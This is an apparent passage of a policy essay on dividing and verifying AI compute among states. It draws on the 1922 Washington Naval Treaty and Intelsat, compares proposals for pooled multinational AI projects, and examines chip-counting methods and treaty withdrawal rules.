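The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy once agreed to national limits on the most powerful weapons of their time. After the First World War, the American, British and Japanese governments all planned to build many new battleships, but Congress disliked the American plan and Britain could hardly afford its own. At a conference in Washington, the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the three countries stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years, scrap many of those they had, and keep the American, British and Japanese fleets in a ratio of 5:5:3.

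The Washington Naval Treaty, which the five powers signed in February 1922, turned this ratio into tonnage.

| Country | Limit on capital ships (tons) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

The ratio roughly followed the fleets that the three largest naval powers already had. Japan's economy was less than a fifth the size of America's, so allotting ships by national income would have given it far fewer. Japanese naval planners still thought 60% of the American total was too little and wanted 70%, which they considered the minimum for winning a war against the United States. Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, accepted 60% because he expected Japan to lose an unlimited arms race against a much richer country.

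Japan also got a concession outside the ratio. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to build new naval bases or fortifications in the Pacific region, which made a smaller Japanese fleet much safer near home. A compute treaty might need a similar side deal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips and agrees to slow down after China threatens war. In return, China might also get the previous generation of American models, or a share of the economic gains, without getting more chips.

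The Washington Naval Treaty also limited the total tonnage of aircraft carriers, but not how many cruisers, destroyers and submarines a country could have. Hughes wanted to extend the ratio to cruisers and destroyers, but Britain and France refused. The treaty only limited each of these smaller ships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and navies began competing to build cruisers of exactly that size. Similarly, if a compute treaty counted only the fastest data-centre chips, countries could buy huge numbers of chips just below the cutoff.

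The limits on capital ships reduced the fleets. The United States scrapped or cancelled 30 ships, Britain 23 and Japan 17, and the countries later extended the limits in a second treaty. But many Japanese officers never accepted the lower ratio, and a faction around Admiral Katō Kanji wanted equality with the United States. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it was leaving, which ended the treaty for everyone two years later. The United States, Britain and France signed a replacement in 1936, but it achieved little without Japan and Italy.

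The Washington Naval Treaty lasted fourteen years, which is respectable for an arms treaty, but the way it ended is worrying for anyone who wants to base a compute treaty on current holdings. China might find a fixed 10% tolerable while American companies are pulling ahead, as Katō Tomosaburō found 60% tolerable for Japan. It might see the same share as an insult once Chinese factories could supply much more.

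### Dividing 20 million chips

Suppose the world's governments wanted to divide the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025. The table shows five ways to do so, with shares of GDP and population rounded to the nearest per cent. Under parity, the United States and China would have equal amounts and every other country would keep what it has.

| Basis | United States | China | Everyone else |
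|---|---|---|---|
| Present holdings, by location | 14.4 million (72%) | 2.0 million (10%) | 3.6 million (18%) |
| GDP at market exchange rates | 5.2 million (26%) | 3.4 million (17%) | 11.4 million (57%) |
| GDP adjusted for local prices | 3.0 million (15%) | 4.0 million (20%) | 13.0 million (65%) |
| Population | 0.8 million (4%) | 3.4 million (17%) | 15.8 million (79%) |
| Parity | 8.2 million (41%) | 8.2 million (41%) | 3.6 million (18%) |

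The United States would lose compute under every rule except present holdings. It would lose 43% of its chips under parity, nearly two-thirds under GDP at market exchange rates, and 94% under population. China would gain under every rule except present holdings, and most under parity, which would quadruple its compute. The rest of the world would gain nothing under parity and most under population. Each of the three would therefore prefer a different rule, and the United States and China would both have good reasons to resist the population rule, which most of the world's people might consider fairest.

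The other countries wouldn't agree among themselves either. India and Japan each have a little under 4% of the world's GDP, but India has about 18% of the world's population and Japan has about 1.5%. A cap based on population would allow India 3.6 million H100-equivalents but Japan only 300,000.

Negotiators would argue even about present holdings, because China's share depends on the method of counting. The CAIS Action Fund, an American advocacy group, puts it at 15%. China would gain another million H100-equivalents under that figure, but lose nearly a million under Epoch AI's ownership estimate. The negotiators of 1922 had much less to argue about because they could list the battleships by name.

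American companies might not have to give up any chips, because the world's stock is growing so fast. If it tripled again in a year, to 60 million H100-equivalents, a 26% share would be 15.6 million, slightly more than the United States has already. The other countries could reach their shares by buying new chips. But American buyers would get only 1.2 million of the 40 million new chips, or 3%, and they would probably see that as a sacrifice. A population rule would take longer. The current American stock would not fall to 4% of the total until the world had 360 million H100-equivalents, which would take more than two and a half years of annual tripling.

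Growth in the world's stock of chips helps only if the treaty allows it. If governments wanted to slow AI by freezing the stock at 20 million chips, China or India could gain chips only if someone else gave them up. But a treaty that fixed only shares wouldn't stop an arms race. At a limit of 72%, the United States could buy 18 chips for every seven that the rest of the world bought. The Washington Naval Treaty avoided this by fixing tonnages, which limited each fleet's total size as well as its size relative to the others.

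### Who gets the chips at home?

The main danger of national allotments is that they would give governments new power over private companies. Companies own most AI chips, so a government that must keep its country below a limit will have to decide who at home may have compute. Dividing battleships among countries created no such power, because governments owned the battleships.

The five American hyperscalers own more than 10 million H100-equivalents. Some of those are abroad, but an American allotment of 5.2 million would still force the government to choose which companies had to sell chips or move them to other countries. To enforce its choices, it would need a register of every large cluster and the power to block purchases. A president could then reward a company that helped him and deny chips to one that refused. He could cite the treaty as his reason, and the company would struggle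 to prove that he had another motive.

When a country's allotment is larger than its present stock, the danger is that its government could choose who gets the new chips, without having to take any from their current owners. Under parity, China could add 6.2 million H100-equivalents, and the telephone companies its government owns would be obvious candidates to receive them. An allotment meant to balance China against the United States could therefore strengthen the Chinese state at home.

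A common ceiling on training gives governments less of this power because they can apply the same limit to every company without choosing among them. Officials could still misuse the approval process for medium-sized runs. A chip club may give governments more of this power. Belfield suggests that they could prevent a company from building up a large stock of chips unless it accepts safety rules. This would help them restrain a reckless developer, but they could use it just as easily against a critic.

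Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement could help authoritarian governments, since it would centralise AI infrastructure and track researchers. They answer that the current path is worse, because if a private company builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, perhaps only one to ten people will control the most powerful technology in the world. They also recommend precautions such as narrow legal powers, transparency and international control.

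This is a reasonable defence of a treaty that prevents superintelligence. It is much less convincing for national allotments, which would let countries keep building more powerful AI, with each government deciding who builds it. Allotments could protect people in other countries by limiting how much compute any one government could gather. They would give people little protection from their own government, which could still control all the compute its country was allowed.

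### A domestic cap inside the allotment

Supporters of allotments could reply that each country should also have a domestic cap. The treaty would limit the country's total, and a national law would limit each holder to a fraction of it. Under parity with a 20% domestic cap, the largest American holder could have

8.2 million × 20% = 1.64 million H100-equivalents.

That is about 8% of the world's compute. At least five holders would have to share the American allotment. If the law counted the federal government as a holder, its own chips plus any compute it had reserved through compulsory contracts couldn't exceed 1.64 million either. Google would have to give up about two-thirds of its fleet.

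Combining a national limit with a domestic cap on companies seems legally straightforward. Miotti's treaty, for example, expressly allows its members to adopt further rules of their own. A national allotment could also make the domestic cap more stable. If a law caps each company's share of the actual national stock, one company's sales abroad lower the limit for all the others. A cap based on the national allotment would stay at 1.64 million however many chips a rival sold.

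Capping each company at a share of its country's allotment works well only when the country has nearly filled that allotment. China has about 2 million H100-equivalents, and under parity it could have 8.2 million. A cap of 20% of the allotment would let one Chinese company hold 1.64 million immediately, which is 82% of the country's present compute. The law could prevent this by basing the cap on the country's actual stock until the allotment was filled, but until then each company's limit would again change whenever other companies bought or sold compute.

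A full allotment also shuts out new companies. Once a country reaches its limit, a new company has to wait for an existing holder to sell or retire chips instead of simply ordering new ones, and five companies with 20% each would have little reason to give up chips to a sixth. A government could auction temporary permits to hold chips, with no bidder allowed more than 20%. Since AI chips typically last only a few years, the permits could expire after a similar time. An auction would give officials fewer opportunities for favouritism than case-by-case decisions, as long as they couldn't choose who was allowed to bid.

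A cap on each holder is harder to apply when the government controls the companies. Suppose China received 3.4 million H100-equivalents on the basis of GDP and adopted a 20% cap, or 680,000 for each holder. If the law treated state-owned companies as separate holders, five of them could hold the whole allotment and still comply. If it added them together, as the European Commission did in the EDF case, they could hold only 680,000 in total, and private companies would have to hold the rest. The Chinese government would probably never agree to that.

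A domestic regulator might not enforce the cap reliably. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, warns that Chinese regulators can lack the independence, power or incentives to uphold national law consistently, let alone a treaty. The essay doesn't present this as fatal, and cites China's civil nuclear industry, where domestic regulators work alongside the IAEA and most observers think the system has succeeded. But the Chinese government and its nuclear regulators both want to avoid accidents, whereas a regulator trying to keep compute out of the government's hands would be working against its employer.

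The treaty could require every member to keep a domestic cap, so that a government that abolished its cap would be breaking the treaty, but other governments might not care much if one did. China's main concern would be how much compute the United States had in total, since Washington could probably direct much of it in a war whether five companies owned it or one. The American government would think the same way about China. Each might overlook the other's violations at home in order to keep the limit on national totals.

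People would have to rely on their own courts and legislatures to enforce the nested cap. American courts might be able to enforce it, since the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills. In a country where courts would not dare to rule against the government, the treaty would require the government to control every large cluster, and the domestic cap would do little to limit how it used that control.

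## Could frontier compute be pooled in an international body?

Under a treaty limit, each country holds back in return for the other countries' restraint. Pooling would also give each country a share in a joint project. Several states would put money or chips into frontier compute that they own and govern together, and they might also give up training the most powerful models on their own. CERN, near Geneva, is a similar arrangement in which governments jointly pay for particle accelerators that few of them could afford alone.

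Pooling makes more sense for training models than for running them. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, point out that the cost of training a model doesn't depend on how many people will use it, so ten countries can share the cost of one model. The cost of running it rises with the number of users, and each country has its own users to serve. A pool would therefore probably be used for training, while governments and companies kept most of the chips that run the finished models.

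### Four designs

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose the strictest pool. AGI (artificial general intelligence) roughly means AI that can do most work at least as well as people can. The consortium would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and would work at one high-security site in a neutral country such as Singapore. Its members would make cloud companies block any other training run above 10²⁴ FLOPs, the same ceiling as the draft treaties. *Taking control* (2023) also recommends combining the consortium with a global ceiling, so that its researchers wouldn't have to race anyone. Any state could join and share the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues don't propose a voting rule or discuss whether governments would accept the ban.

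Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author calls a work in progress, describes a project led by a group of democracies. The founders would be the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries essential to making chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founders to make it easier for China to join later. The project would hire one or more AI companies to build AGI, and members would need its approval for any outside training run above 10²⁷ FLOPs. A million H100s would take about 12 days to reach that threshold, so companies could still train very large models without approval.

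In a blueprint published by Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis and colleagues propose that countries other than the United States and China combine their existing and planned data centres, build a few core sites and train frontier models together. The participating countries would not restrict anyone else, and at first they would still depend on American chips.

Belfield, who also proposed the chip club, suggests a partnership between the United States and its allies, which he compares to the programme that developed the F-35 fighter. The partners would jointly order the next generation of AI chips and put them in American data centres. Other developers could carry on, but chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps exclusively for a time. The partnership would later pass the chips on to licensed users in member countries.

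| Proposal | Members | Chips and their location | Votes | Rival projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Any state | The consortium's own, at one neutral site or in fewer than ten linked labs | No rule proposed | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOPs |
| Forethought | Nine founders, with others able to buy in | The project's own, half in the United States and half in other founding countries | 52% for the United States | Approval needed above 10²⁷ FLOPs |
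| Abecassis and colleagues | States other than the United States and China | Members' data centres and a few core sites | No weights proposed | No restriction |
| Belfield | The United States and its allies | Jointly bought, in the United States | Washington decides and consults allies | No ban, but the partnership gets new chips first |

### How Intelsat shared ownership and votes

Forethought modelled its project on Intelsat, a consortium that the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States had the technology and money to build a global network alone. It took on partners mainly because it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence in developing countries, and a system imposed on them would have won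 less goodwill.

The first agreement, the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), made the members joint owners of the satellites and control facilities. Each member owned a share in proportion to its contribution, and its votes matched its quota of the costs. The founders based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic, which gave the United States about 60%. Later members together could receive no more than 17%, and Forethought notes that this kept the American share from falling below 50.5%. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system.

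The United States could win ordinary votes alone. Important decisions, such as budgets and the choice of satellites, needed a vote share at least 12.5 percentage points above the largest member's, which meant 72.5% when the United States held 60%. The United States could therefore block any important decision, but it needed a few allies to pass one. If the members were deadlocked for 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 points for some decisions.

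The permanent agreement took effect in 1973 (United Nations Treaty Series, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, 1981). It made Intelsat itself the owner of the satellites and tied each member's investment to its use, so a member that accounted for 30% of all use had to supply 30% of the capital. Each governor's share of the board's votes also depended on use but could not exceed 40%, and the other governors divided any excess equally.

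If a compute pool with 20 governors adopted these rules and the United States accounted for 72% of its use (the US share of the world's compute by location), the United States would supply 72% of the capital but cast only 40% of the votes. The other 19 governors would split the 32-point difference, gaining about 1.7 points each.

A member with 40% could still block most proposals, because a substantive decision normally needed at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes. But the agreement also let a proposal pass if all but three governors supported it, however few votes they had. On a board of 20, any 17 governors could overrule the largest member. A compute pool would need a similar rule to stop its largest member from having a permanent veto.

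Intelsat is fairly encouraging evidence that a dominant country will accept a smaller share of the votes. The United States' share fell from about 60% to at most 40%, partly because it had promised at the start to renegotiate. Forethought's proposed AGI project includes a similar promise, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes first. But a country that had largely controlled AGI for five years might have little reason to keep the promise, since its partners could no longer put much pressure on it.

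Intelsat is a less encouraging model for limiting states. The 40% rule capped members' votes but not their use of the system. Armed forces also had their own satellites, so the pool never included the communications that mattered most to them. An AI pool that exempted military compute would have a larger gap, because the same chips can train models for civilian and military work.

Intelsat never had a complete monopoly. The Soviet Union launched a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, though it stayed small. Under Intelsat's 1973 agreement, the members' assembly could only make recommendations about separate systems. Intelsat still kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. It became a private company in 2001, after regional satellites and fibre-optic cables had taken much of its business.

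### Would states still build up their own compute?

An exclusive pool would take over frontier training from member governments as well as their companies. Under MAGIC's rules, neither a defence ministry nor a company such as Google would be allowed to train an advanced model. The rules would therefore cover state projects that a domestic cap would probably miss.

But the members could keep most of their chips. MAGIC would ban large training runs but allow large data centres, and under Forethought's proposal, members would explicitly keep the ability to buy the best chips. The United States could then run about seven copies of the pool's model for every one China ran, the same ratio as under a common ceiling on training.

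Belfield's partnership might absorb more compute than the two exclusive pools, even though it bans nothing. If the world's stock of chips triples in a year and few old ones retire, two-thirds of the chips at the end of that year are new. A partnership that got all the best new chips first would soon have handled most of its members' compute. Belfield is mainly thinking of chips for large training runs, so the partnership's share would probably be lower, but the US government would control all of it.

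Countries outside a pool could continue their own AI development unless the members had leverage over them. Hausenloy and colleagues propose restricting exports of chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to states that refused to sign or broke the rules. Forethought proposes cutting countries off from AI-related trade if they trained frontier models without permission. Countries that stopped would get cheap access to some of the project's models and a share of its profits without having to join. Like the American export rules, these measures would have less effect on a country that can make its own chips. If China refused both to join and to stop, it would keep all its state-backed compute and could add whatever chips Huawei produced.

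A voluntary pool like the one Abecassis and colleagues propose would add another holder of compute without capping anyone's share. The pool might also be small. They cite a count of known clusters from October 2025 that gave the United States 1,079,000 H100-equivalents, China 231,000 and the other G7 countries a combined 79,000. The count is far from complete, but the gap is large. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If each chip equalled 2.3 H100s, as Nvidia's Blackwell chips do by Epoch AI's method, the five sites would have about 1.15 million H100-equivalents. That is less than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and it would be about 0.6% of the world's stock at the end of 2027 if that stock kept tripling every year.

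Abecassis and colleagues argue that the pool wouldn't need to match American spending. They cite DeepSeek and Mistral, which built models not far behind the leaders at lower cost, and suggest that the pool could pursue new training methods. They also accept that members would probably have to invest much more to keep up. The pool could well give its members a good model that no foreign company can switch off, which would be valuable even if the model weren't the best available. But it would do very little to counterbalance the compute available to the American or Chinese government.

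Pooling can make compute accumulate faster. Forethought wants its proposed project to do training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than otherwise, so that it gets far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments. Forethought admits that this would bring AGI sooner, and thinks the extra control would be worth it. That may be right, but the project would have no upper limit on its own chips.

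National allotments would also need a rule for dividing the pool's chips among countries. Suppose Forethought's project had 4 million H100-equivalents. A treaty could count 2 million towards the American allotment because half the chips are in the United States, or 2.08 million because the United States has 52% of the votes. It could also count all 4 million because the United States could decide most matters alone. The European Commission's reasoning about Chinese state companies supports counting all of them. If the treaty counted only some, a government at its limit could keep expanding through a pool it controlled.

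### Could the host country seize the site?

A single site would be easy to inspect, but its host country could seize all the computers at once. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore because it is stable and on good terms with both the United States and China. Singapore would have little reason to provoke either country by seizing the consortium's computers, but it would struggle to defend the site if one of them tried to take it. Intelsat was less exposed to seizure because its satellites were in orbit, although its control stations were on the ground.

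The United States would hardly need to seize the chips in Belfield's partnership, because they would already be on American soil, protected by American security agencies, and the American government would make the final decisions. Allies could complain or leave, and those that supply the chip industry could threaten to stop, but none of this would get back the chips they had paid for. Belfield also notes that the East Asian allies rely on the United States to defend them against China, so they might hesitate to leave.

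Forethought takes the danger more seriously, and considers the possibility that the United States takes over the data centres once the project has created AGI. Putting half the chips in other founding countries would keep that half out of US reach. The leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically possible, the project would encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that decrypting them would require the agreement of six of the nine founders.

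If the United States defected, the encryption would matter more than the kill switches. The country already has 14.4 million H100-equivalents, so it could manage without the project's chips, but it would badly want the model. For a smaller host such as the Netherlands, the chips themselves would be very valuable.

Neither safeguard is very reliable. Engineers normally have to decrypt a model's weights inside the chips that run it, so splitting the key protects a stored copy better than one already in use. A host with physical control of a data centre could try to disconnect the kill switch before anyone used it. If a single founder could shut down every site, it could blackmail the rest, but requiring several founders to agree would give the host more time to disconnect the switch. Even if both safeguards worked, the American companies that built the model would still know how to build another.

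Spreading the chips over more countries would reduce how many any one host could take, but might slow the work. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when its developers distributed the work. He also thinks several sites would be harder to secure and monitor. Abecassis and colleagues accept some of these drawbacks, partly because national data centres can contribute to a joint training run while each country keeps full control of its own machines. A member that left their pool could keep its own chips, but couldn't easily take anyone else's.

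### Would a single pool be the worst concentration of all?

People who fear concentrated power might see a worldwide monopoly on frontier AI as the worst remedy. The argument for several independent projects, which could check one another and refuse improper requests, applies to international bodies too. Belfield concedes that his partnership could take the world "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". Forethought lists concentration of power among its main hesitations when it compares an international project with well-regulated private companies.

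Belfield and Forethought both defend pooling by comparing it with alternatives they consider worse. Belfield argues that the rising cost of training will leave very few projects anyway. He ranks the allied partnership as less prone to misuse than a corporate or national project, because allies and investors would want to know what it was doing. Forethought thinks an international project would constrain the United States more than a purely American government project would, because each member would fear domination by the others and insist on checks. It also argues that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so the median leader in a coalition is much less likely to want this than a randomly chosen one.

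This last argument works only if the median leader has some power. Under Forethought's voting rule, the United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide most questions alone. If an American president wanted to misuse the project, well-meaning leaders of other countries could block only major decisions, such as which company builds AGI, when to deploy a model and whom the AI must not be loyal to. Dividing the project's compute among its users isn't listed as a major decision, so the United States could presumably do that by itself.

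Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes, and the arithmetic is tighter than it looks. The other eight founders would share 15%, countries in good standing would share 10%, and other investors could buy the remaining 23%. The United States and all the other founders together would have 67%, barely enough. But companies can buy some of the 23%, and they get no votes. If companies bought all of it and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would have

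52 ÷ 77 = 67.5%,

which would let it reach two-thirds alone. Forethought's main proposal has a second safeguard, because two-thirds of the founding countries must also agree. Its draft treaty leaves this out. Any government thinking of joining should insist on putting it back, and an Intelsat-style limit of 40% on any member's votes would help too. Even so, the other founders are all close American allies, so their votes might be less independent than the rule assumes.

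Having several sites could help guard against seizure and also against secret loyalties in the models. As an alternative to one site, Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a network of fewer than ten labs, each with its own scientific direction. If the labs could examine one another's models, they might notice a secret loyalty that one group had missed or planted. But the labs would still share a governing body, whose leaders might be able to order all of them to cooperate.

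Sharing access to the models would probably spread power the most, but that depends on what members receive. MAGIC would mainly share results, such as new medicines, and would vet its research before sharing it, even with member states. MAGIC's staff could then have far better AI than any government, and member governments would have to trust them. The other designs could let members use the models over the internet, which would be better, but the pool could cut them off. Abecassis and colleagues warn that American and Chinese providers can degrade or withdraw their services, and a pool under American control could do the same to its members.

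Members would have more independence if they held their own copies of the model. Belfield suggests that the partnership could send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, much as a uranium enrichment plant supplies fuel to nuclear power stations. Inspectors would check that nobody copied the weights or gave the model dangerous abilities. Thieves would have more places to steal the weights from, but no single host could deny the model to everyone else.

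However, members would run these copies on their own chips. The pool would still need a limit on each member's national compute to stop any one government from having far more AI workers than the others.

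## Could powerful states be checked, and would they accept limits?

A government has far more power to enforce a cap on a company than anyone has to enforce one on a powerful state. It can audit the company's records, fine it, and order it to sell chips or split up. A state has to consent to inspection and can usually leave the treaty that provides for it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that even the IAEA, the usual model for an AI inspectorate, works with the consent of the states it inspects and can't shut down their nuclear plants remotely.

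Finke assumes that great powers would face only minor material penalties for breaking an AI agreement, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Reputation matters most to a state that needs to trade, and a state with very advanced AI might need trade less. A treaty would therefore depend on whether other countries could detect cheating and whether the strongest members wanted to stay.

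### Ways to count a country's chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the readiness of 20 methods for monitoring chips, checking claims about them and enforcing rules. "Currently deployable" methods have a working prototype or product, "near-term" methods need engineering but no fundamental research, and methods that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype. The ratings come from one researcher's reading of published work, so governments may know of better equipment.

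| Method | Readiness | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Near-term | Who holds each registered chip | Chips that nobody registered |
| Trade records | Currently deployable | Chips that cross a border | Chips that a country makes and keeps |
| Satellite images | No separate rating | Large data centres | Who owns the chips inside, or what they are doing |
| Power data | Currently deployable for finding large users | How much electricity a site draws | Whether the site is running AI |
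| On-site inspection | Currently deployable | The number and type of chips at a site | Unknown sites, or changes between visits |
| Location checks by chip software | Near-term | Roughly where a chip is | What it is doing |
| Meters built into chips | Requires R&D | How many calculations a chip has done | Anything about chips without meters |

A registry suits a compute cap best because it counts the chips themselves. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think inspectors could already track new AI chips from the factory to the data centre, because so few companies make them. They assess technical feasibility but not legal, commercial or political obstacles.

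A new registry would miss older chips, but these would soon matter less if the world's stock kept growing. If the stock tripled every year and the registry recorded every new chip, unregistered chips would make up at most a third of the total after one year and a ninth after two. But under a treaty that froze the stock, factories would make only replacements, so inspectors would have to find the old chips or wait several years for them to wear out.

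Researchers can already link most existing chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents to particular companies. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China as a whole and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That is equivalent to 7% of the compute located in the United States, but half of the 2 million H100-equivalents located in China. Locating chips is harder than identifying their owners. Epoch AI's map of large data centres covers sites with only 15% of the world's AI chips, though it was never meant to include smaller sites.

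Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. In one test, an image classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. This test is thin evidence for a precise threshold, and intelligence agencies may do better. But if a government were concealing its compute, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

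Power data can support the satellite images but seldom shows conclusively what a site is used for. A steady load of 10 megawatts might come from an AI data centre, a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill. The United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of about 10 gigawatts. Inspectors would also need electricity companies' records, which a government could withhold.

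How much a missed site matters depends on the rule. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, a size far too small for a satellite to recognise. A national allotment leaves more room for error. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents equals only 0.5% of China's compute, so inspectors would have to miss 20 such sites to undercount by 200,000 H100-equivalents.

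A share is harder to check than an amount because it depends on everyone's holdings. Suppose China had exactly 2 million H100-equivalents and let inspectors count them all, but the world total was somewhere between 18 and 22 million. China's share would be between 9.1% and 11.1%, and nobody could tell whether it was obeying a 10% limit. Fixed limits, like the tonnage limits in the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, would avoid this problem.

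### Devices on the chips

Software could confirm a chip's location by sending it a coded message from a server at a known place and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

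Meters that count a chip's calculations are much further away. Nvidia's H100 already has such counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to stop a government from changing the readings. Reliable meters might take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread through enough of the world's chips. If work began now, they would be widespread by about 2032 at the earliest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that chipmaking could have spread to more countries by then, and the United States and its allies might no longer be able to insist on meters in everyone's chips.

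Experts disagree widely about whether chip devices could ever satisfy rival governments. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". The devices may not have to be perfect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that a device that clearly shows tampering would be good enough, as the IAEA's methods are meant to expose cheating more than to make it impossible.

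Inspectors could verify a limit on how many chips a country holds without most of this technology. They can count chips and read their model numbers, but to enforce a ceiling on training they also have to know what the chips are being used for. National allotments would therefore be easier to verify than most of the treaties researchers have drafted, but nobody has drafted a treaty that would set such allotments.

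### Why state holdings are harder to count

A domestic regulator can use records that companies already keep. Cloud companies' billing records show which customers rented which chips, for how long and at what price. Auditors, lenders and tax officials also have their own reasons to look for errors in a company's accounts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates billing records as an excellent tool for domestic regulation but a poor one for a treaty. The records don't cover chips that an owner keeps for its own use, as a defence ministry would.

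Domestic chipmaking removes another source of evidence. If Nvidia sells chips to a Saudi company, its sales figures should roughly match customs records. Chips that a Chinese factory makes for a Chinese ministry never cross a border, so they leave no customs records, and the factory may not publish its output. Forecasts of China's production in 2026 already differ by more than a factor of two, and estimates of the chips smuggled into the country differ by more than a factor of five. To get more accurate figures, foreign inspectors would have to enter Chinese chip factories, which the Chinese government might consider as sensitive as its data centres.

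Military secrecy is probably the hardest obstacle. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a trade-off between transparency and security, which is most acute when basic facts such as a site's location or computing capacity could reveal strategic secrets. Inspectors would need these facts to enforce a compute cap, but an enemy could use a list of military data centres to choose targets.

The UN brief suggests some compromises. Governments could fit tamper-detecting meters that report how much power the chips use without revealing the work they do. They could also run sensitive checks in neutral data centres that both sides had built and secured. These measures would help only at sites that a government had declared. Negotiators could instead exempt military compute, but the exempt sites would then be an obvious place to put any compute above the cap.

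Secrecy would probably hide more of China's compute than of America's. American companies own most of the compute that the US government could reach, and many of them publish accounts, so a foreign government could estimate the American total fairly well without an inspection. State-owned companies, local governments and smugglers account for a larger share of the compute in China. American negotiators would therefore have more to gain from inspections, and Chinese negotiators might ask for something in return.

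A domestic cap could make a later treaty easier to check, because a government would need a register of large chip owners to enforce the cap, and a treaty could start from the same register. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends starting with domestic rules, then moving to bilateral agreements and then a wider treaty, as happened with nuclear weapons. But other governments would still have to trust the register. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would verify each other's domestic enforcement.

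### How a state could leave

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty with no withdrawal clause generally binds its members until they all agree to end it. Exceptions apply, for instance, if the members clearly meant to allow withdrawal or if circumstances changed fundamentally in a way nobody foresaw. Finke suggests that an AI treaty might meet the second exception if an outsider had a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members.

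Arms treaties usually make leaving easier than this. Several let a member withdraw after giving notice if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying it needed defences against terrorists and rogue states. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Many members don't recognise that withdrawal, but North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway.

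Finke argues that a state is more likely to break an agreement if it has given up too much control over its own decisions, so a treaty without an exit isn't necessarily stronger. Open withdrawal at least warns the other members. For his example, a ceiling on training agreed between China and the members of NATO, he recommends a five-year treaty. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the ceiling. If members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end.

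Finke would also let a member leave with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. He chose four months because that is roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, and members would need to leave quickly if an outsider were catching up. About 72% of 86 international agreements in a study he cites had longer notice periods.

Four months looks too short for a treaty that limits national totals. Suppose the United States left with 14.4 million H100-equivalents and began tripling its stock every year. After four months it would have

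14.4 million × 3^(4/12) ≈ 20.8 million.

The increase alone would be more than three times all the compute in China today. China would want enough warning to order its own chips and build data centres, which could easily take a year. A long notice period would also suit a leading country that feared a surprise Chinese expansion, although it would keep that country from responding quickly if a third country raced ahead.

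### What happens to the compute when a treaty ends

A ceiling on training would leave most chips where they are, so members could quickly return to large training runs. If the ceiling in the MIRI draft lapsed, a tenth of the American chip stock could complete a training run about 1,400 times the ceiling within 12 days, assuming the chips worked as efficiently as a small cluster. Finke warns that developers who expected the agreement to expire could spend its last months preparing for a burst of development.

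Countries would recover more slowly from national allotments. A country that had sold its surplus chips, or never bought them, would have to obtain new ones when the limit ended. Countries with good access to chip factories would recover first. Two countries could therefore stay level for years under a treaty, then have one pull far ahead soon after it expired.

Raising the limit in steps, as Finke suggests, would make the ending less abrupt, and could work well for allotments too. If members increased every country's allotment by half, each country's share would stay the same, and they wouldn't have to argue again over who deserved how much.

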